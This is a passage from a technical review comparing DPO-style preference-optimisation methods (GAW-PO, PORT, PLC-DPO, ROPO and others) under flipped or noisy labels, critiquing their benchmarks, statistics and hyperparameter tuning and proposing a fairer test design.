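Gate-DPO does not address wrong labels either. If an annotator wrongly rejects the tilt explanation and the policy gives it a high probability, the gate stays open and training lowers that probability at full strength. If the explanation later becomes unlikely enough to close the gate, the slower saturation keeps the push towards the wrong answer strong. Mouiche and Bahi did not flip any labels, so the size of this problem is unknown.

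### Sparing the useful tokens of a rejected response

Instead of one factor for the whole rejected response, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give each of its tokens a weight w_t:

gain(rejected) becomes the sum over tokens of w_t × gain(token t)

The aim is to spare tokens whose suppression would also suppress good behaviour. For each rejected token, the method computes the gradient of its log-probability. It then takes the inner product of this gradient with two others: the gradient for the pair's chosen response and the average of such gradients over the whole dataset. A positive product means that pushing the token down would also make the chosen behaviour less likely. The larger of the two products is the token's score s_t, and

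w_t = σ(−s_t / M), where M is the largest absolute score in that response

The ratio lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Every rejected token therefore loses at least a quarter of its influence on the margin, and the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest. As with Gate-DPO, the smaller rejected term delays saturation.

The weights in the printed examples look sensible. One prompt asks for a JSON array of drug combinations and nothing else, but the rejected response wraps the array in a code block. The marker that opens the block gets a high weight, and the correctly copied drug names get low ones. In a chemistry answer, "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong.

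Computing these gradients over all the parameters would take too much computation, so the method computes them only for a small adapter attached to the frozen model. The weights then stay fixed throughout training. Computing the weights for about 209,000 pairs from Dolci took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run.

With Olmo 3 7B at β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 and DPO averaged 41.02 on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and knowledge. But they used different learning rates (1 × 10⁻⁵ for GAW-PO and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO), so the gap may not come from the weights.

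A test across seven values of β is fairer because both methods used the higher learning rate. They did about equally well at large values. DPO peaked near β = 0.02 and had lost almost all of its ability at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82. That was also better than DPO at any value tested. Dutulescu and colleagues then trained two controls at β = 0.002:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average score | HumanEval+ (code) | Average of the other ten |
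|---|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 | 45.07 |
| 0.489 on every token | 45.73 | 62.40 | 44.07 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 | 43.52 |

The uniform control, DPO-Shift with f = 0.489, prevents most of the collapse. Choosing the tokens adds another 2.1 points, more than half of which comes from HumanEval+, a benchmark that seems unusually sensitive to details of the method. GAW-PO scored only 63.01 there when it sorted the chosen gradients into two clusters, but about 75.6 with four or eight. Without HumanEval+, the advantage over uniform weights is 1.0 point.

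Dutulescu and colleagues did not add any label flips, so these experiments also do not show the effect on mislabelled pairs. On a flipped pair, the comparison with the wrongly chosen response would protect the tokens that support the error. The dataset-wide gradient could partly offset this by protecting good tokens in the wrongly rejected response, but the pair's own chosen response supplied the larger of the two scores for 79% of tokens.

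### Weighting tokens by importance

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents TI-DPO, which weights tokens in both responses by how strongly the model's final prediction depends on them. It measures the size of the gradient with respect to each token's embedding, then mixes this with a bell curve that favours the middle of the response. Because the method uses only the size of the gradient, the weights do not indicate whether penalising a token would help or harm the chosen behaviour.

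The method averaged 62.3 on six benchmarks across three models, compared with 57.7 for DPO. It also adds a second loss that pulls the policy's output towards the chosen response. When Dutulescu and colleagues reran it without that loss, it scored 40.91, slightly below DPO's 41.02. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, instead ask the model to judge the pair and take the weights from its attention as it does so.

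### PORT's theory

PORT, by Zhu and colleagues, is the only one of these token methods with a derivation based on a flip rate for each pair. It lines up the two responses by position and splits the margin into a sum:

m = β × sum of δ_t, where δ_t = gain(chosen token t) − gain(rejected token t)

The method multiplies each δ_t by a weight w_t, and the theory concerns which weights bring the gradient on noisy data closest to DPO's gradient on clean data.

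As in the analysis behind Trim-K, a flip shifts a pair's gradient by an amount that does not depend on the margin, here β times the gradient of the sum of δ_t. If a pair has a flip rate of η, its average error is η times that amount. Weighting reduces this error but adds another, because it also distorts what the policy learns from correct labels. Zhu and colleagues bound the noise error using the average of w η‖∇δ_t‖. They bound the distortion using the KL divergence, which measures how far the weights have moved from being equal. They then minimise

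average of [w η‖∇δ_t‖] + KL/λ

with the average weight fixed at 1. Setting the derivative to zero makes log w equal to a constant minus λη‖∇δ_t‖, so

w ∝ exp(−λ η‖∇δ_t‖)

For example, with λ = 1 and a gradient norm of 5, the weight before rescaling is 0.90 at a flip rate of 2% and 0.37 at a flip rate of 20%.

Each pair has a single flip rate, so the weights within a pair differ only because of gradient size. If every pair has the same flip rate, the formula reduces large gradients whether they come from wrong labels or correct ones.

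Minimising an upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. Zhu and colleagues therefore derive a condition under which a small amount of weighting helps. For uniform flips at rate ε, it reduces to

ε > average of σ(−m)

The right-hand side is the average pair coefficient on clean labels. It starts at 0.5, so the condition fails at the start of training for any flip rate below one half. With 20% flips, the condition requires margins of about 1.39 on the correctly labelled pairs. In Song and colleagues' run on HH-RLHF, the clean pairs still had a coefficient of about 0.42 after 1,200 steps, so the condition would hold only if more than about 42% of labels were flipped. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so weighting could still help before it holds.

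If flips instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, the condition holds when the labels are noisier than the policy's predictions. But this part of the argument assumes that the policy's margins already equal the true reward differences between responses.

### From the theorem to PORT's weights

PORT cannot observe flip rates, and computing a gradient for every token is expensive. It uses probability ranks instead. For each token, F is the share of tokens in the batch that have a lower probability, and the weight is

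w_t = γ exp(−ρ × [F(rejected token t) − F(chosen token t)])

with γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3. The paper is inconsistent about the sign, since the caption of its overview diagram has a plus where the equation has a minus. The minus must be the intended one, because Zhu and colleagues want less weight where the rejected token is surprisingly likely.

This formula differs from the theorem in several ways:

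- **Swapping the responses.** The rank difference changes sign when the two responses trade places, so PORT's weights depend on the label, unlike those in the theorem. That could be an advantage, since label-independent weights cannot restore a pair's clean target margin.
- **Strength of the proxy.** Across 8,752 tokens, the rank difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the simulated noise rate times the gradient norm. It therefore accounts for about 20% of the variation.
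- **Alignment by position.** After the two responses diverge, the tenth token of one may have nothing to do with the tenth token of the other.
- **Size of the weights.** The theorem requires an average weight of 1. With PORT's settings, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, so no position counts less than it does in DPO.

The last point complicates the comparison with the DPO-based baselines. They used β = 0.1, whereas PORT with ρ = 0 would be ordinary DPO with β = 0.15. In the hyperparameter search, γ also affected the validation margin far more than ρ did. With ρ = 0.3, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the margin from 0.09 to 0.31. With γ = 1.5, the margin stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 for all three values of ρ.

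PORT's rank rule also conflicts with Gate-DPO's rule. PORT gives its largest weights to positions where the rejected token is unlikely and the chosen one is likely. This strengthens the push on unlikely rejected tokens, while Gate-DPO weakens that push to limit squeezing.

### PORT's results with flipped labels

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on AlpacaFarm with 30% of labels flipped, using three random seeds. PORT won 67.6% of comparisons against the model before preference training, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. DPO won 56.8%, and the best alternative, SamS, which selects the pairs to train on in each batch, won 64.8%. With Qwen3-4B, PORT won 53.6% and SamS 53.8%, while DPO won 46.3% and so did worse than the model before preference training.

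On HH-RLHF, a classifier measured how often each model's responses to 100 risky prompts were safe.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 54% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 53% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 48% | 53% |

The advantage over DPO is substantial, but with 100 prompts each figure has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points, so the advantage over the best other method could be chance. GPT-4's win rates on the same prompts add little evidence because they track the safety rates almost exactly. All three methods with a safety rate of 48% across these runs have a win rate of 61.8%, whereas independent measurements on 100 prompts should differ more.

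A safe response can also be useless. Given a prompt about how to take a sister for a walk by the river and push her in, PORT produced a long, rambling message about Mother's Day, a winery and ice cream, and the classifier counted it as harmless.

There is some evidence that the ranks carry information about label quality. Zhu and colleagues compared the average token rank of the chosen and rejected responses in 128 pairs, before any preference training. A reward model agreed with the label on 83% of the pairs with a wide gap and 59% of those with a narrow one. But the ranks were averaged over whole responses, so this result supports weighting pairs as much as weighting tokens. Giving every position in a pair the pair's average weight would test whether the token weights matter, and running DPO at β = 0.15 would show how much of the gain comes from γ.

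## How the methods compare with each other and with well-tuned DPO

Three teams have compared several of these methods on randomly flipped labels, and their rankings differ. The table shows percentage win rates with 30% of labels flipped. A dash means the team reported no score for that method in that test.

| Method | SymPO study, HH-RLHF | SymPO study, UltraFeedback | PLC-DPO study, Vicuna | RW-DPO study, UltraFeedback |
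|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.5 | 57.0 | – | 34.5 |
| cDPO | 80.6 | 55.4 | – | 29.9 |
| rDPO | 81.0 | 56.6 | 26.9 | 40.0 |
| Dr. DPO | – | – | 33.8 | – |
| RE-PO | – | – | 38.8 | – |
| ROPO | 82.8 | 61.0 | 56.9 | – |
| Sigmoid loss | 83.9 | 62.8 | – | – |
| PLC-DPO | – | – | 61.9 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | – | – | – | 55.1 |

The scores are on different scales because the studies used different baselines. In the SymPO study, GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the dataset's reference response. In the other two studies, a Skywork reward model compared each answer with one from DPO trained on clean labels, so a score of 50% means the method did as well as DPO without flipped labels.

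### Small differences in the SymPO study

Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass over 20,000 pairs, with β at 0.1 and the same learning rate for every method. Plain DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF fell only from 84.5% to 79.6% as the flip rate rose from 0 to 40%. cDPO and rDPO did no better, although both received the true flip rate. At 40% flips, ROPO's loss (without its filter) scored 81.2% and the sigmoid loss scored 82.1%.

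These averages cover ten random seeds, but the seeds varied only how the trained models generated their answers. With no flips, DPO, cDPO and rDPO have identical losses, and their scores on each dataset differ by at most 0.2 points. The averaging therefore removed most of the sampling noise, but it doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the team retrained the models.

Much of the advantage over DPO remains when no labels are artificially flipped. On HH-RLHF, ROPO leads DPO by 1.8 points with no flips and by 1.6 points with 40% of labels flipped. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss leads by 3.0 points with no flips and by 5.2 points with 40% flipped. These losses may be less affected by errors already in the datasets, or the chosen learning rate may suit them better than it suits DPO.

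The rDPO result is also in some doubt, because the formula that Nishimori and colleagues print for rDPO adds a term that the method should subtract, which turns it into label smoothing with a larger step. Their printed cDPO formula has its two weights swapped, but they cannot have run it that way, since it would have reversed every label in the test without flips. The rDPO error may likewise be in the printed formula but not in the code they ran.

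### Large differences in the PLC-DPO study

Cho and colleagues found much larger gaps, but from very little data. Their published flip test used the 80 Vicuna prompts and one training run per method, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each win rate has a standard error of up to 5.6 points from the choice of prompts alone. PLC-DPO led ROPO by four prompts at 30% flips. ROPO also scored ten points higher at 20% flips than at 10%, although more noise should not raise its score.

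The variation between training runs is just as large. When Cho and colleagues trained DPO on clean UltraFeedback with three seeds and compared each model with the first, the average win rate on Vicuna was 41.3%, rather than the 50% expected of equally good models. In the same test, ROPO averaged 58.5% and PLC-DPO 66.3%. On the two larger prompt sets, both methods clearly beat DPO and were nearly level with each other. ROPO averaged 58.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 55.8% on UltraFeedback, while PLC-DPO averaged 59.4% and 54.8%.

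Their widest comparison covers 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, each scored against DPO trained on the same data.

| Method | UltraFeedback (21) | HH-Golden (15) | Nectar (14) | ORPO-mix (7) | All 57 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 41.2 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 | 36.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
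| γ-PO | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 42.5 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 36.5 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 12.7 |

rDPO's second place comes entirely from HH-Golden, where GPT-4 rewrote the chosen responses. Without that dataset its average drops to 47.1%, the lowest of the six. It is also unclear which method this is. In their list of baselines, Cho and colleagues cite a paper on separating length from quality as the source of rDPO, while in their review of earlier work they cite Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' noise correction.

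ROPO nearly matches PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback but does badly on HH-Golden and Nectar. Its worst score, 12.7%, is on Nectar, which Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean. This is possibly because ROPO discards a fixed share of high-loss pairs, and in a clean dataset most of those are hard pairs with correct labels. With 30% of Nectar's labels flipped, ROPO won 69.3% of comparisons on three benchmarks, close to PLC-DPO's 72.3%.

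### Why the results conflict

The choice of opponent can reverse how a method's win rate appears to change with noise. On Nectar, the opponent was DPO trained on the same flipped labels, so it got worse as the noise rose, and PLC-DPO's win rate climbed from 50.0% to 72.3%. On Vicuna, the opponent was always DPO trained on clean labels, and PLC-DPO scored a little lower at 30% flips than at 5%. The rise on Nectar therefore reflects DPO's decline as much as PLC-DPO's own performance.

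The win rates also depend on the judge. Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-judge some of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers. On Vicuna, PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO was 76.9% with the reward model and 61.3% with Claude, while ROPO's was 71.9% and 55.0%. Both were about 16 points lower with Claude, a drop about three times the gap between the two methods. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates with Claude were almost equal, at 56.8% for PLC-DPO and 56.5% for ROPO.

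The value of β may explain why Dr. DPO, γ-PO and RE-PO all average about 50% over the 57 settings. At the small β of 0.01 that Cho and colleagues used, many of these formulas barely differ from DPO. For example, DPO gives a pair at m = −0.3 a coefficient 1.35 times that of a pair at m = 0.3, while Dr. DPO gives the two pairs equal coefficients. At β = 0.1, the same log-likelihoods would produce margins of −3 and 3, and DPO's ratio would rise to 20 while Dr. DPO's stayed at 1. Dr. DPO therefore changes DPO's weighting far more at the higher β. PLC-DPO standardises the margin and ROPO's filter ranks pairs by loss, so a small β does not weaken those two rules in the same way.

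The same arithmetic helps explain why the uniform corrections rank as they do. At a noise rate of 0.3, the ratio is 2.2 for cDPO, 1.35 for DPO and 1.1 for rDPO. Because flipped pairs tend to have lower margins, cDPO concentrates on them more than DPO does, and rDPO less. In the rerun of Cho and colleagues' benchmark in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, which used three training seeds and 2,000 prompts, rDPO scored higher than DPO and cDPO scored lower at every flip rate. The three methods ranked in the same order in the tests of PACMR-DPO. After a single epoch in the rerun, when margins were smaller, their scores were within about a point of each other.

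The kind of noise can also change the ranking. When Xu and colleagues made the flip rate depend on each pair's features, cDPO, rDPO and ROPO were all moderately more robust than DPO. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, a noise-rate correction that did well against random flips lost its advantage when an attacker chose the flips. The method that did best in that targeted test was designed for differences between training and test data, not for wrong labels, and it deviated from clean DPO even without an attack.

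Comparisons at extreme noise rates can be misleading. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO, Dr. DPO and a new variant, DPO-PRO, with 0%, 30% and 60% of labels flipped. DPO-PRO generally did worse than the others at low noise and better at 60%. But with 60% of labels flipped, most labels favour the worse response, so a method can do better just by learning less from them.

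### A controlled study of 20 variants

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the broadest test of whether the loss matters. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five runs each, using the same data, optimiser and code. The training pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K problems, and the score was accuracy on the GSM8K test set. Because 19 comparisons with DPO would produce some false positives by chance, Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of 0.05.

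No variant beat DPO by that standard. The table shows some of the variants most similar to the methods that weight each pair, with the best and worst variants for comparison.

| Variant | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO (best) | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| RobustDPO | 50.9% | +1.1 | 0.44 |
| cDPO | 50.7% | +1.0 | 0.49 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
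| FocalPO | 47.0% | −2.7 | 0.17 |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| SimPO (worst) | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

FocalPO reweights pairs by how well the model already ranks them, and β-DPO adapts β to the data. Li describes RobustDPO as distributionally robust, like Dr. DPO. The study did not include ROPO, γ-PO, RE-PO, PLC-DPO or the sigmoid loss.

Li's conclusion that changing the loss brings negligible gains, about one percentage point, is firmer than the data support. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, so with five runs each, a typical variant would have to beat DPO by roughly 6 points to pass the corrected test. ORPO's gain of 4.1 points would matter in practice, but the study can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

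A programming error adds to the uncertainty. Li found that the training code used the same data order for every seed. After Li fixed this and retrained five of the main methods, their ranking held. But Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants each had the same final loss across all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy reported for every variant.

The study's larger limitation for noisy preferences is its data. Li did not deliberately flip any labels, and GSM8K answers can be checked, so most labels were probably right and methods that protect against wrong labels had little to correct. The study is useful evidence that these methods bring no large benefit on clean mathematical data, but it cannot show whether they help when labels are wrong.

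The results may not hold for larger models. SimPO was the worst offline method at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% and DPO scored 83.9%. Li also used each variant's published default settings, so a variant's low score could be due to its settings rather than the method itself.

### When a weight acts as a learning rate

A sample weight multiplies a pair's gradient, so it changes the size of the training step as well as the balance between pairs. With simple gradient descent, halving every weight is the same as halving the learning rate. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, and with an assumed noise rate of 0.3, the gradient coefficient is 0.20 for cDPO, 0.25 for the sigmoid loss, 0.50 for DPO, 1.00 for ROPO's loss and 1.25 for rDPO. Using the same learning rate for all of them is therefore not a fair comparison.

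AdamW, the usual optimiser, offsets part of this difference. It divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which cancels any constant factor but adjusts slowly when the factor changes. At a common setting the average spans about 1,000 steps, while one pass over 20,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes only 625. If a method's weights shrink during such a run, the steps shrink too, much as they would under a faster learning-rate decay.

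β has a similar double role, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed in August. It scales both the margin and the gradient. Let Δ be the difference in gains, so that m = βΔ. If training effectively stops once a pair's gradient falls below some tolerance τ, it stops at

Δ = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1)

When β is at most 2τ, the pair never moves. Above 2τ, Δ rises with β until about β = 4.6τ, then falls. Kruzhilov saw this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by simple gradient descent. The model moved furthest from the reference model at β = 0.002, less far at 0.01, and hardly at all at 0.0005. This contradicts the usual advice that a smaller β lets the policy move further.

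In the same formula, a uniform weight w replaces β/τ with wβ/τ. If τ is about 0.0006, as Kruzhilov estimates, and β is 0.01, halving every weight reduces the final Δ from about 275 to 199. At β = 0.002, halving the weights prevents training from starting. So a method that gives all pairs less weight could look robust to wrong labels only because it learns less from every label.

The loss may not reveal such a difference. Kruzhilov compared a run with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 with one that doubled β and halved the learning rate. The validation losses were nearly identical, but one policy had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and the two policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and subtracting a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged but lets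 developers tune β and the learning rate separately.

### How much tuning DPO can gain

In October 2026, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues measured how much ordinary DPO depends on the learning rate and β in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on Dolci with many combinations of the two settings. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations in a four-by-four grid were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

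PLC-DPO's average win rate of 60.5% corresponds to about 74 Elo points, a quarter of that range. This comparison is rough because the models, data and judges differ. Cho and colleagues also gave every method the same learning rate and β instead of tuning DPO. They tried PLC-DPO with 24 other settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, and all of them beat DPO, with win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from one lucky choice of settings, but a better learning rate for DPO might still remove much of it.

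Stopping training earlier could also help DPO. On HH-RLHF, Cho and colleagues found that every method eventually got worse, but PLC-DPO did so much later. After 45% of the run, PLC-DPO still won 87.8% of comparisons on prompts from that dataset, while the other methods won 62.0% to 73.8%. Comparing each method at its own best checkpoint would show how much of this advantage depends on when training stops.

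Good settings are hard to find without testing the trained models. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the rank correlation between validation loss and benchmark performance was only 0.10 to 0.18. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss gave, on average, a result about halfway between the best and the worst, and at the smallest size it picked the worst model for chat. This is partly because losses at different values of β aren't comparable, but even with β fixed, the correlation ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

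Settings copied from another experiment are also risky. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best settings for Dolci were the worst of the nine tested on UltraFeedback. Rankings of the settings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were negatively correlated with those at 4 billion and above. A baseline that uses "standard" DPO settings may therefore be weak. Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these reversals could be due to chance, though their two judges largely agreed on chat rankings above the smallest size.

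### What equal tuning leaves in a simulation

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also compares the methods after tuning each one on the same clean validation data. The comparison uses simulated pairs and a linear model, so the true preferences are known. It scores each method by the angle between the learned and true parameters. A smaller angle means the method orders responses better, regardless of the size of the margins.

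| Method | Random flips | Flips tied to a feature | Flips on clear pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.078 |
| DPO | 0.383 | 0.591 | 0.150 |
| rDPO | 0.383 | 0.592 | 0.147 |
| Forward correction, one noise rate | 0.374 | 0.571 | 0.093 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.377 | 0.577 | 0.111 |
| RW-DPO | 0.378 | 0.566 | 0.092 |

When labels were flipped at random, DPO ordered responses almost as well as any of the corrections. The methods differed more in total error, which also depends on the size of the parameters. It was 0.632 for DPO and 0.381 for RW-DPO. Most of that gain therefore came from restoring the size of preferences that noise had shrunk. When the flips depended on a feature of the pair, every method remained far from the result with correct labels.

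Weights help most when flips occur only on clear pairs, where a wrong label is easier to detect. In that setting, RW-DPO removes about four-fifths of the damage from the flips. The forward correction does almost as well with a single noise rate and the same kind of loss as UDPO. That loss already discounts strongly contradicted labels, so a separate reliability estimate for each pair adds little.

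The simulation's linear model, trained on ample data, cannot reproduce memorisation or squeezing, and developers rarely have clean validation labels. Still, its results suggest that some large gaps between methods in language model experiments come from differences in training and tuning rather than better identification of wrong labels.

### What a fair test would require

A fair test would tune DPO as thoroughly as the methods it is compared with. Each method would get the same number of trials over learning rate, β and training length, with a separate search at every noise rate. Researchers would choose the settings by judging answers to one set of prompts and report results on another. The search need not train every candidate to the end. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings after about 30% of training had correlations of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ones. Reporting each policy's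 KL divergence from the reference model would show whether a method does better by staying closer to that model.

The test would need natural errors as well as injected ones, because random flips lack the patterns of real mistakes. To produce natural errors, an AI judge could label pairs of mathematical solutions without seeing the correct answers. Comparing its labels with those answers would show which labels are wrong. A third dataset could contain reversed labels on one kind of prompt, such as requests that a model should refuse.

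Each result should cover at least five training runs, with seeds that change the order of the data. The prompt set should be large enough to detect the expected gain. A standard error of one percentage point requires about 2,500 prompts. A second judge, unrelated to any model used for weighting, would help reveal shared biases.

A weight-shuffled control would test whether the weights pick out the right pairs. At each training step, researchers would compute the weights as usual, then assign them at random to the pairs in the batch. This would preserve the average weight at each step. If the shuffled version did as well as the original, the benefit would come from the size of the updates rather than from which pairs get more weight.

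Existing results approximate this control for PLC-DPO. If its weights on reversed labels were shuffled across pairs, PLC-DPO would on average become cDPO with a noise rate equal to the mean weight. In the rerun with 10% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's final model put an average weight of 11% on reversed labels and won 53.7% of comparisons. cDPO with a noise rate of 10% won 43.9%, and DPO won 45.9%. It therefore seems to matter which pairs get more weight on the reversed label. This fits the idea that PLC-DPO gains by weakening the updates from contradicted pairs, whether or not they are mislabelled.

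A stricter version would shuffle weights only among pairs with nearly the same margin. That would show whether annotator reliability, quality scores or a learned weighting network adds any information beyond the margin.
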